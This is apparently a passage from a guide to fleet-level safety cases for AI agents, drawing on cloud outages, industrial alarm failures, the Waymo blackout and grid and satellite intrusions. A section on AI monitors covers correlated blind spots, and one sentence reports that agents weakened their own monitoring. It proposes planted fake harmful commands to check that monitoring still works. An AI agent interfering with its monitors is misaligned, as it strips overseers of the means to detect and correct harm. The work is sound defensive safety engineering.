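> No change to the model, code, prompts, settings or data reaches a second cell until the first cell has completed 130,000 tasks with it without meeting a stop criterion. If a release causes recognisable harm in at least 1 task in 43,000 during that time, the company has at least a 95% chance of halting it in the first cell. Emergency fixes may move on from the first cell after 20 minutes, which protects only against faults that affect at least 1 task in 100.

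The narrower claim leaves latent defects, and harm that takes more than six days to appear, to the stopping claim.

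## Showing that the fleet survives a control-plane outage

Staged rollouts protect the fleet only against changes that go through the stages. The control plane can also cause harm without a release, by stopping or by sending a wrong command generated by one of its own programs. The outage claim is that the agents keep behaving safely in both cases, and that staff can restore the control plane before the outage becomes a fleet loss.

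The top claim already sets the example fleet's deadlines at four hours for a mass stoppage and ten minutes for a loss of supervision.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on October 19, 2025, computers in Northern Virginia could no longer find the address of DynamoDB, an AWS database service that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes act in a particular order.

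A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which addresses DynamoDB should use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that one can fail without stopping the updates. That night, two of the copies interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner wrote many newer plans in the meantime, and a second Enactor quickly applied the newest.
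3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, and it didn't check again.
4. The second Enactor began its usual clean-up of very old plans and deleted the one that was now in use.

This left the address record empty and the system in a state where no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. A fourth Enactor would not have helped, because the fault was in how the copies interacted.

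When DynamoDB failed at AWS, virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, but customers couldn't start new ones. AWS manages each physical machine under a lease, which it renews through a check every few minutes. The check needs DynamoDB, so the leases gradually ran out. A machine without a lease keeps running its existing virtual servers but can't accept more. Engineers call this static stability, which means that a system that loses its control plane continues on its last good state.

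Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, about two and a half hours after the failure began, but the disruption lasted almost twelve hours longer. The lease system tried to renew so many leases at once that requests timed out before it could complete them. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue until the system made no progress, a condition known as congestive collapse.

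The example fleet could get stuck in the same way. Suppose all 10,000 agents try to log in to the shared gateway at once after an outage. The gateway can handle 800 logins a minute, and an agent that has waited five minutes gives up and sends a new request. In the first five minutes, 4,000 agents get in. The gateway then spends seven and a half minutes on the other 6,000 requests, which the agents have already abandoned. By the time it reaches their second requests, they have abandoned those too, and no more agents ever get in. If the cells took turns, the gateway could log in all 10,000 agents in twelve and a half minutes.

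AWS had no established procedure for the collapse. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers restricted incoming work and began restarting some of the lease managers, which emptied their queues. All the machines had leases again by 5:28. New virtual servers then started without working network connections, because the system that sets those up also had a backlog.

Health checks made this worse. They tested new servers before the network was ready, so the results alternated between failure and success. The checking system then removed working load balancers (which spread traffic across servers), leaving some customers with too little capacity. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

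Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a similar mistake in a service that supports OpenAI's models in Sweden. On September 29, 2026, copies of the service ran out of network connections and couldn't reach their database. Their health checks required a database connection, so the system kept restarting them, which left fewer copies to handle the traffic. Availability didn't begin to recover until engineers removed the database from the health check more than five hours later. An operator that restarts agents whenever they lose their connection to the gateway could create the same loop, and each restart might also interrupt a database change.

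AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against wrong plans. It also promised to cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, to test recovery of the lease system, and to limit incoming work based on queue length. These three measures would also help in outages with other causes, so they are the better models for a safety case.

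### Continuing on the last good state

Static stability is harder to achieve for an AI agent than for a virtual server. A running server needs little from its control plane, but an agent has to check every command with the gateway and call the model for every step. The company therefore has to decide, for each component, what the agents do when it stops. The table describes a fleet in which each cell has its own copy of the gateway, and each copy stores the last rules it received from a central system.

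| What stops | What the agents do | Deadline for repair |
|---|---|---|
| Update channel | Continue with the current release | None, but no correction can reach the agents |
| Central gateway rules | Continue with the rules stored in their cell, then pause when these expire | Four hours after the pause |
| Monitoring service | Complete or undo the current database change and pause within ten minutes | Four hours after the pause |
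| Staff login service | Continue, if staff can watch and correct them through emergency access | Ten minutes to open the emergency access |
| Model | Stop, while a conventional program completes or undoes database changes | Four hours |

Stored rules need an expiry time because they may still contain a permission that security staff have just withdrawn. A longer expiry time lets the agents keep working through a longer outage, but it also increases how long a withdrawn permission can stay in effect.

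Expiry can also end static stability by accident. During the October outage, login credentials expired on some clusters of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service. An automatic process tried to replace the clusters' servers, but the replacements could not start. AWS finished repairing the clusters more than a day after DynamoDB recovered.

Agents that restart during an outage need the stored state as well. On September 30, 2026, an overloaded control plane left some of Microsoft's network gateways without their settings after a restart. Microsoft Azure reports that the gateways tried to fetch the settings for about 30 minutes, then loaded their last known good copy and reconnected. The fallback worked, but customers would have been offline for much less time if the gateways had used it sooner.

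A fallback that starts only when a component doesn't respond won't protect against wrong responses. AWS had built its customer support site to bypass an account-data system if requests to it failed. In October the system returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers. The example fleet's cells should therefore treat an impossible response, such as an empty rules file, as a failure.

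No stored state can replace the model, because each step of a task needs a new answer from it. The vendor's outages therefore count towards the company's 10% yearly limit for a mass stoppage. According to Microsoft Azure, a faulty update caused errors for users of GPT-5.2 in seven regions for about 20 hours in March 2026. Azure also records seven and a half hours of trouble with its OpenAI service in May, and the September outage in Sweden lasted almost six hours. The failures in May and September were intermittent, so a fleet might have slowed down without stopping. Still, the company would struggle to defend its 10% limit if it relied on a single host for the model. A second host for the same model would help, but it would not protect against the model's own mistakes.

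### Limits on what one command can change

On July 23, 2026, Microsoft began a repair to one optical device in its West US cloud region. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation of what followed. A program works out which equipment a repair will affect, and for this repair it wrongly included every optical device on the links out of one datacentre. A safety check then had to confirm that one of the datacentre's two redundant paths would stay open.

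The check considered each device separately, so removing a device on either path looked safe because the other path remained. Every device passed, and the system withdrew network routes from many of them at once. Traffic into and out of the region was disrupted for almost five hours, although w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage* (2026) notes that workloads communicating only inside the region were unaffected. Comparing the final list with the original request, which concerned a single device, would probably have exposed the error.

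Cloudflare's outage of February 20, 2026 began with a clean-up job. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, which Cloudflare announces to other networks. The job was supposed to fetch the prefixes marked for deletion, but it sent the deletion filter without a value (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). The server treated the empty value as a request for all the prefixes, and the job started to delete them.

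An automated job at Cloudflare withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that pace, it would have removed them all in a little over three hours. The job was part of Cloudflare's programme to make its network safer, and it replaced a manual process that the company considered risky. Cloudflare now plans to add a circuit breaker that halts changes when they are too fast or too broad.

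The example fleet needs a limit of 500 on the total number of agents that automatic commands can change over a period. Limiting each command to 500 agents would not be enough, because a job that worked through its list gradually, as Cloudflare's did, could send 10,000 commands that each change one agent. A central counter could enforce the total, but it would be one more shared component that might fail. Instead, each of the 20 cells can refuse further automatic commands once such commands have paused, reconfigured or removed 25 of its agents, which caps the total at 500. Each cell should then stay closed to automatic commands until a person has investigated. If the cells reopened every four hours, a runaway job could still affect 3,000 agents a day.

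Approved releases need an exemption from this limit because they have their own stages. An emergency halt needs one too, since it has to reach every agent.

### How much spare capacity the cells need

An outage often removes part of the fleet while the work continues to arrive. Suppose the agents' normal 50 tasks a day are 80% of what they can do. The whole fleet then has capacity for 625,000 tasks a day and does 500,000. If it loses 14% of its capacity, about the share that was missing before the Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026, it can do 537,500:

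500,000 / 537,500 = 93% load

If demand rises by 8%, customers send 540,000 tasks a day, which is 2,500 more than the agents can do. The highest normal load that would survive both problems is:

(1 − capacity lost) / (1 + rise in demand) = 0.86 / 1.08 = 79.6%

The fleet's 80% is just too high. The next table gives the same calculation for the loss of whole cells, assuming the remaining cells take over their work.

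| Cells lost | Load on the remaining cells | Rise in demand they can absorb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 25% |
| 1 | 84% | 19% |
| 2 | 89% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 94% | 6% |
| 4 | 100% | None |

An excess of 2,500 tasks a day is about 100 an hour, which does little harm if those tasks wait. It becomes dangerous if overloaded cells crash, because each crash adds work to the remaining cells. The safety case therefore needs evidence that a full cell turns away new tasks and completes the ones it has.

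Spare capacity also determines how long recovery takes. If all the agents stop for one hour, about 20,800 tasks pile up. At 80% load, the fleet has room for about 5,200 extra tasks an hour, so it needs four hours to catch up. At 93% load, it needs more than 13 hours. The fleet may therefore return to normal long after a supplier announces that its service has recovered. *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua) reports that 16 of 19 dependent services still had open incidents after Microsoft declared the outage over. Some of those services may only have been waiting to make sure that the repair held.

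### When rerouting contains a fault and when it spreads it

Moving work away from a failed cell contains the fault if the cause doesn't move with it and the destination has enough spare capacity. In October 2025, AWS customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, because only the Northern Virginia region had lost its DNS record for DynamoDB.

If the work itself causes an outage, rerouting that work moves the cause to another region. On February 2, 2026, Microsoft's cloud accidentally blocked access to files that virtual machines need when they start. When engineers restored access, the delayed operations resumed at the same time and overloaded an identity service in the East US region. According to Microsoft Azure, programs retried their failed requests, and the routing system sent the retries to West US, which became overloaded too. Microsoft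 added servers twice, but the retries still exceeded what the service could handle, so it had to remove all the traffic and then let it back gradually.

A shared defect can also make the failover destination fail. In April 2026, part of a network control service in East US stalled in one of the region's three zones, which Microsoft normally keeps isolated from one another. Microsoft Azure reports that similar problems appeared in a second zone about two hours later, and in the third as load moved across the region. A recent version of the service contained a hidden fault that made failover and recovery harder. Microsoft promised to divide the service into smaller parts so that each failure affects fewer customers.

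Even a local fault can spread if the locations receiving the rerouted traffic are too full. A German trade report, *Google Cloud* (2026), describes an October power failure in one of Google's London zones that lasted longer because the fallback zones were overloaded. The routing system also needs data on which locations have spare capacity. During the March problem with GPT-5.2, that data was incomplete, and the system sent too much traffic to a few regions while others had capacity to spare.

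Sometimes it is best to move the source of the problem. In May 2026, Microsoft traced an overload of its OpenAI service to repeated requests from one internal program and stopped the overload by giving that program a separate group of servers.

The example company has good reason not to reroute work when one cell fails. Its cells serve separate groups of customers, so agents could take over another cell's work only if they had access to that cell's customers, which would make a break-in more damaging. An agent that took over a half-finished database change might also repeat a step. If the company lets the failed cell's work wait, at most 500 agents stop, which is within the limit for a fleet loss. Rerouting still makes sense for urgent tasks that no agent has started, as long as the receiving cells can refuse them.

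### Recovery tools that work during the outage

In July 2026, Microsoft's automatic rollback system detected that the devices had failed but couldn't repair them, because it needed the datacentre connection that the faulty command had cut. Microsoft had done better in an earlier outage of Front Door, the service that directs traffic to its websites. InfoQ (2025) reports that engineers moved the company's administration portal off Front Door early in the recovery so that administrators could get back in.

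A recovery tool that works for most users can still fail for those with the worst damage. In February 2026, Cloudflare told customers they could restore their prefixes through its dashboard. The web hosting company Laravel (2026) found that option locked and had to wait for Cloudflare. About 300 prefixes had also lost the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's services, and engineers did not finish restoring them until late that evening.

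Each cell in the example fleet should keep its last good release, rules and settings on its own machines, along with a program that can install them without the central systems. Staff need a way to reach that program without the normal login. The evidence is a timed recovery by engineers who don't know beforehand what has failed.

### Tests a reviewer should ask for

Design documents can't show that cells are separate or that a fallback works, so a reviewer should ask for tests on the running system. The company can run them first on a cell that handles copies of customers' databases and then on a live cell.

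| Test | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Cut one cell off from the whole control plane | Its agents pause safely within ten minutes, with no database half changed |
| Block only the central gateway rules until the stored copy expires | Agents continue on the stored copy, then pause |
| Restart all the agents in a cell while the central rules are blocked | They load the last good rules within a few minutes |
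| Send an empty rules file | The cell keeps its old rules and raises an alarm |
| Send an automatic command to all agents, then thousands of commands to one agent each | Each cell refuses after 25 agents |
| Make the health checks fail for agents that work properly | The system removes only a limited number of agents and alerts staff |
| Switch off three cells at the busiest hour | The other 17 continue and turn away work they can't handle |
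| Reconnect every cell after an hour's outage | All agents log in, and the backlog clears in about four hours |
| Restore the control plane without the normal login, office network or update channel | Staff finish within four hours |

These tests don't require anyone to predict the cause of the next outage. AWS could hardly have foreseen the exact timing of its Enactors, but a test that deliberately emptied DynamoDB's address record would have shown what would happen to everything that depended on it.

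The length and size of a test matter as much as what it switches off. A 20-minute test wouldn't reveal a credential that expires after six hours, and reconnecting one cell wouldn't show whether the shared login system can handle all 20 reconnecting.

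## Showing that supervision keeps up when many instances need help

Supervision can fail while every part of the control plane is running, because staff may miss an alarm, misread it or have too many requests to answer. The supervision claim for the example fleet therefore has three parts:

- The monitoring service and the reviewers notice when agents do harmful work.
- If the monitoring stops working, staff find out within ten minutes, the company's limit for a loss of supervision.
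- When one event makes thousands of agents ask for help, the reviewers answer in time and don't approve harmful changes in the rush.

Controllers in industrial control rooms have done this kind of work for decades. Many control rooms use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems, which collect readings from distant sensors, display them to the controllers and carry the controllers' commands back to equipment such as valves and pumps. Attackers have broken into SCADA systems, but supervision has also failed without any attack.

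### The silent alarm failure of 2003

On August 14, 2003, a blackout hit parts of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to Ohio, where controllers at the utility FirstEnergy had lost their alarms without knowing it.

The alarm software stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. The rest of the SCADA system kept collecting valid data, so the controllers could have checked the grid screen by screen if they had known to. At 2:41 the server running the alarm software failed. A backup server took over the stalled software and failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the IT staff, who restarted the main server but didn't tell the control room. Their diagnostics showed every program running, but the alarms were still frozen.

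A neighbouring utility phoned at 2:32 about a power line that had briefly tripped. The FirstEnergy controller had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines touched overgrown trees and failed, and the blackout began a few minutes after 4:00. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American grid reliability body NERC, also faults the controllers for not suspecting the software until they had gone more than 90 minutes without a new alarm.

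FirstEnergy had nothing to warn its controllers that the alarm system had failed. The example company can build such a warning by planting a fake harmful command in each cell every minute. The command goes through the same monitoring as a real one and should raise an alarm on the reviewers' screens, where a program confirms that the alarm arrived and clears it. If two alarms in a row don't arrive, a timer on separate machines alerts staff and pauses the cell's agents. Checking only that the monitoring server responds wouldn't be enough, because FirstEnergy's restarted server passed that kind of check. The company should also vary the fake commands, since each one tests only the kind of harm it imitates.

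### Pipeline alarms that controllers missed

Controllers can also have too many alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studied this problem in *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2005), which reviewed the 13 hazardous-liquid pipeline accidents that the NTSB had investigated between April 1992 and October 2004. Some aspect of the SCADA system made ten of them more severe. The main problem was the delay between a controller recognising a leak and starting to limit it.

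The sample contains only accidents and leaves out the leaks that controllers caught in time, so ten out of 13 is not a failure rate for SCADA. The NTSB therefore also surveyed control centres (87% responded), visited 12 pipeline companies and interviewed 69 people.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005), a letter to the pipeline regulator, describes how a controller missed a leak near Gramercy, Louisiana, in 1996. An alarm showed that more liquid was entering the pipeline than leaving it, but it came 11 seconds after one alarm and 4 seconds before another. The controller didn't read it to the end and misunderstood it. When the same kind of alarm appeared on its own an hour later, he recognised the problem. The company later cut its leak alarms from 150–200 a day to 60.

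In the survey, more than a quarter of the companies didn't rank alarms by urgency, and 26 of 78 control centres had no plan for reviewing them. Only 23 of 91 had simulators, although leaks are too rare for controllers to learn about them on the job. These figures are more than 20 years old, and pipeline companies have probably improved since then. An AI operator can still ask the same questions about its own alarms and training.

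False alarms would be a serious problem for the example fleet's reviewers, who normally get about 1% of tasks, or 5,000 a day. If the agents attempt five harmful changes a day, the upper bound from the company's tests, at most one request in 1,000 concerns a harmful change. At that rate, a reviewer who handles about 42 requests in an eight-hour shift would see a harmful one roughly once in 24 shifts. After weeks of approving harmless requests, many reviewers would start approving requests without much thought. The company can plant one harmful request in each shift, which should keep reviewers more alert and lets the company measure how many they miss.

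### The Marshall oil spill

At 5:58 p.m. on July 25, 2010, an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, during a planned shutdown. Its owner, Enbridge, ran it from a control centre in Edmonton, Canada. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the control centre received several alarms within minutes, including one for a large imbalance between the oil entering the line and the oil leaving it. An analyst attributed the imbalance alarm to column separation, a bubble of vapour in a line that oil doesn't completely fill. The alarm then cleared because the shutdown had stopped the flow.

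The next shift restarted the pipeline at 4:04 a.m. and pumped for about an hour while the alarm kept returning. Oil was going in at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal had received only about 71,000 gallons since the restart. Enbridge required controllers to shut the line down if they couldn't resolve column separation within ten minutes, but a shift leader used a draft procedure that allowed more time. The team tried again at 7:20 and pumped for another half hour. The two restarts accounted for 81% of the roughly 843,000 gallons that spilled.

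One controller told a colleague that it looked like a leak. The team still accepted the analyst's explanation of column separation, although that usually occurs where a pipeline climbs or descends and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. Later that morning, a regional manager saw no need to send anyone to look, partly because nobody had phoned the company. But residents had been calling 911 about the smell since the previous evening. At 11:17 a.m., more than 17 hours after the rupture, a gas utility worker told the control centre that there was oil in the creek, and staff began closing valves within a minute.

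A time limit that the team couldn't extend would have helped much more at Marshall than better detection, because the alarms worked. If the controllers had stopped each restart after ten minutes, they would have pumped for 20 minutes instead of 90.

The example company can adopt a similar limit. If the monitoring service raises a serious alarm about a cell and nobody has ruled out harm within ten minutes, the cell pauses. Only someone who took no part in the first diagnosis may restart it, and that person should review the records before hearing colleagues' opinions. If a customer reports damage that the dashboard doesn't show, staff should assume the dashboard may be wrong until they have checked the customer's system directly.

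### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its driverless cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. When it is unclear whether a car can proceed, it may request confirmation from a remote assistant, a person who gives advice but doesn't drive, and then wait for an answer. This rule is cautious for one car, but hundreds of cars reached dark traffic lights on the afternoon of December 20.

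The table combines Waymo's times with those in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first signals go dark; Waymo reports no notable trouble in the early hours |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
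| About 3:00 | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 | Firefighters leave for another fire, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
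| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out |

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, and over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both wrongly count the stops as more than 1,500 separate cars, nearly twice as many as Waymo had there.

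SFMTA found 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. The agency believes the true number is higher because its staff were too busy to record every incident. Most reports came after the suspension, which ended new trips but left cars standing in the road.

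Emergency dispatchers had to wait in a separate queue. Between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m. they called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline during another emergency in June 2025, when they made five calls without getting an effective response.

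### Waymo's account and its critics

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days after the blackout, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It attributes the delays to a backlog created by a concentrated spike in requests. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution during early deployment and was now adapting it to the size of its fleet. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo representatives apologised for the communication failures.

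Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune that the cars' software had apparently worked and that the incident was an "operational management failure". Koopman thinks Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests may have caused longer delays than a shortage of assistants alone would have. Smith also points out that some cars were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

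The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that one car can usually deal with a dark signal, but no evidence that the supervision centre can keep up. Outsiders need the number of requests, the waiting times and the number of assistants on duty to judge that, and Waymo hasn't published these for the blackout. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, Waymo at first withheld even the number of stalled cars as a possible trade secret, though it released the count of stops three weeks later.

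Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how often their remote assistants intervene, and all seven refused to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). A reviewer of a fleet-level safety case should not accept a supervision claim without a figure for how often supervisors intervene.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, as of February 17, 2026. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, or fewer because not all the vehicles are active at once. The assistants answer requests and don't watch the cars continuously, so this ratio can be manageable on a normal day. If all 829 cars in the blackout area had called 70 assistants at the same moment, each assistant would have had about 12 cars waiting.

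Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. SFCTA adds that Waymo has a new system for prioritizing problems and gives its hotline staff more training. A California law required operators of driverless cars to have, by July 1, 2026, a line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

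A fix for dark signals won't prevent a surge in help requests that has another cause. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo had expanded to 15 US cities by August and that its cars kept encountering situations they had no set response for. On November 18, 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams. Reducing the fleet is a sensible precaution before a predictable event, because cars in the depot can't call for help, but a blackout or a faulty software library can cause a surge without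 warning.

### The queue for 40 reviewers

The example fleet's 40 reviewers take about 3 minutes per request, so together they can handle 800 an hour. The agents do about 20,830 tasks an hour. When 1% of these need help, about 208 requests arrive each hour and occupy only about ten reviewers, so the centre looks overstaffed on most days. It starts to fall behind when more than about 3.8% of tasks need help, because requests then exceed 800 an hour.

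Now suppose that a popular software library changes without warning and 20% of tasks ask for help:

requests per hour = 20% × 20,830 ≈ 4,170

growth of the queue = 4,170 − 800 = 3,370 an hour

After two hours, about 6,700 requests are waiting. Once demand returns to normal, the reviewers can work through 800 − 208 = 592 of them an hour, so they need more than 11 hours to clear the backlog. The next table shows how strongly these figures depend on the length of the surge.

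| Length of the surge | Requests waiting at the end | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 280 | 28 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 1,680 | 2.8 hours |
| 55 minutes | 3,090 | 5.2 hours |
| 2 hours | 6,730 | 11.4 hours |

Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests rose. A similar delay at the example company would take up more than five hours of the reviewers' time.

The table assumes that an agent sets a paused task aside and starts another. If each agent waits for its answer instead, requests arrive more slowly as more agents stop. After two hours, about 4,600 agents are waiting, and the queue clears in about seven hours. But if reviewers answer requests in the order they arrive, more than 2,000 agents are idle for over four hours, which the company defines as a mass stoppage. To avoid one, the company has to end such a surge within about 80 minutes.

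Covering the surge would take 208 reviewers on duty instead of 40, and most would have nothing to do on a normal day. Asking the 40 to work faster would be worse, because they would have to make each decision in about 35 seconds. Reviewers can make mistakes even without a surge. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

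Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. The company normally gets about 17 requests in five minutes. An alert set at 50 in that time would seldom go off by chance, but a surge to 4,170 an hour would trigger it within the first minute. A program could then stop the agents from starting more tasks that involve the changed library. If this takes effect after five minutes, the backlog is about 280 requests.

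Staff can also answer identical questions together. If 90% of the requests are about the same library change, one answer can settle all of those, and reviewers can easily handle the other 417 an hour. But a wrong answer would reach thousands of agents at once, like a bad release. The company should treat a group answer as an emergency update and try it in one cell for 20 minutes first.

Reviewers should handle the remaining requests in order of how much harm a delay could do. An agent that has stopped halfway through a database change comes before one that hasn't started. The company can avoid many urgent cases by having agents ask questions before they begin a change. Waymo's cars instead waited for an answer when they were already in the middle of the road.

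### AI monitors

People can't read everything the fleet does. At 3 minutes a task, checking all 500,000 daily tasks would take about 1,040 reviewers on duty around the clock. The monitoring service therefore needs AI monitors, models that read the agents' actions and flag the suspicious ones. The company can run more copies of a monitor when demand rises, which it can't do with trained staff.

An AI monitor may have the same blind spots as the agents it watches, since models' errors are often correlated. The risk is probably greatest in a surge, because whatever caused the agents' errors may also cause errors in the monitor. The team at Marshall had plenty of people who effectively shared one opinion, and a thousand copies of one monitor could have the same problem.

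Suppose the company lets AI monitors answer enough requests to keep the queue for humans from growing. In a two-hour surge, the monitors would answer about 6,700 requests. If a tenth of these are for harmful changes and the monitors miss a tenth of those, they approve 67 harmful requests. If they miss all of them because they share the agents' confusion, they approve 670, and about 650 agents make harmful changes. That is more than the 500 that count as a fleet loss.

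The company can limit this risk by letting AI monitors sort, group and refuse requests and pause agents, but not approve changes that would otherwise need a person's sign-off. The monitors will refuse some requests and pause some agents needlessly, but the company can tolerate those mistakes better than harmful changes.

Reviewers can look for blind spots by reading a random sample of the tasks that the AI monitors passed. At three minutes per task, reading 3,000 tasks a day, enough to catch most 1-in-1,000 faults, would occupy about six of the 40 reviewers around the clock. The reviewers normally have that much time to spare and can stop sampling as soon as a surge begins. The method works only if a person can recognise the harm in three minutes, which may not be possible for a subtle change to a large program.

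Agents may also interfere with their monitors. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. The example company should therefore keep the monitoring service's settings out of the agents' reach. The fake harmful commands in each cell would help show whether anything had switched the monitoring off anyway.

### Drills for the supervision centre

SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of a company's driverless fleet, and joint exercises to test those plans. The example company can run its own exercises on copies of customers' databases. In a useful drill, the company sends reviewers 4,000 requests an hour during a night shift without warning them, and includes 59 requests for harmful changes.

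The drill has to continue until the reviewers have dealt with all 59 harmful requests. If they refuse every one, the company can be 95% confident that they would approve fewer than 5% of such requests under similar pressure. The company should repeat the test on a quiet day to see how much the rush affects the reviewers' judgement.

Other drills can recreate the failures in the control rooms. Engineers can freeze the alarm display while the server still passes its health check, then time how long staff take to notice. A senior colleague can offer a confident but wrong explanation for a serious alarm to test whether the team still pauses the cell after ten minutes. Someone outside the company can ring the emergency line during a surge and record how long it takes to reach a person.

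The company needs to repeat the drills when the fleet grows as well as when the software changes. With 20,000 agents and the same 40 reviewers, the queue would start to grow when 1.9% of tasks needed help, instead of 3.8%. Normal demand would still occupy only about half of the reviewers, so staff might not notice how much the margin had shrunk.

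## Showing that one intrusion cannot command the whole fleet

A shared control plane also gives an attacker one place from which to direct every agent. The intrusion claim for the example fleet is:

> No single stolen credential, shared weakness or hostile input gives an attacker effective command of more than 500 agents, and staff can regain control without using the systems the attacker has captured.

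Attackers have effective command when they can decide what the agents do to customers' systems, either by giving orders or by planting text that the agents obey. Attackers who can only read data don't have effective command, although the data may include a key that would give it to them. The company accepts a 1% chance per year that attackers gain effective command.

The best public evidence on this claim comes from energy and satellite networks, where attackers have reached many sites through one shared element.

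### Ukraine, 2015

On December 23, 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine, and about 225,000 customers lost power. The attacks began within 30 minutes of each other. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that the companies believe the attackers had already obtained legitimate credentials. The US team relied on interviews and couldn't examine the technical evidence.

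According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the attackers caused the blackout by operating the distributors' own control systems, and the malware that wiped computers only delayed the repair. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* instead attributes the blackout to that malware. The three distributors used different control software, but this didn't protect them, because each system accepted commands from anyone with operator access. A fleet with two AI models behind one staff login would have the same weakness.

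The attackers also disabled the devices that carry commands to the substations, so staff switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours. Two months later, the distributors were still running under constraints.

SANS and E-ISAC suggest letting each workstation control only one area of the grid, much as a cell's credential should work only in that cell. They warn that attackers may then bypass the workstations and send commands directly, so the equipment also has to check where a command came from.

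### Viasat, 2022

On February 23, 2022, the day before Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers entered the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the US company Viasat. Early the next morning, they used it to send destructive commands to many home modems at once. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports that 40,000 to 45,000 modems were knocked offline.

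The damage stayed within one consumer section of the network, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). Government and mobile users of the same satellite kept their service. This is some evidence for cells, but Viasat managed those users directly, while a contractor ran the section that failed, so the separate management may have mattered as much as the division of the network.

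Viasat initially found no evidence that the attackers had used its normal update process. But The Record reports that in 2023 Viasat's security chief described how the attackers had reached a server that delivered software to the modems. Anyone who had cited the first account as evidence that the update channel was safe would have had to revise their argument.

The attack also cut the service link to 5,800 Enercon wind turbines in central Europe. They kept running in automatic mode, and grid operators could still limit their output, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption*. Enercon had reconnected just over half of them by late March (Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*), but took almost eight weeks to reconnect more than 95%. Many wind farms had no backup link. Viasat's security chief said the company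 hadn't known that a large wind farm depended on its service, so an operator can't expect its suppliers to find such dependencies.

### Poland, 2025

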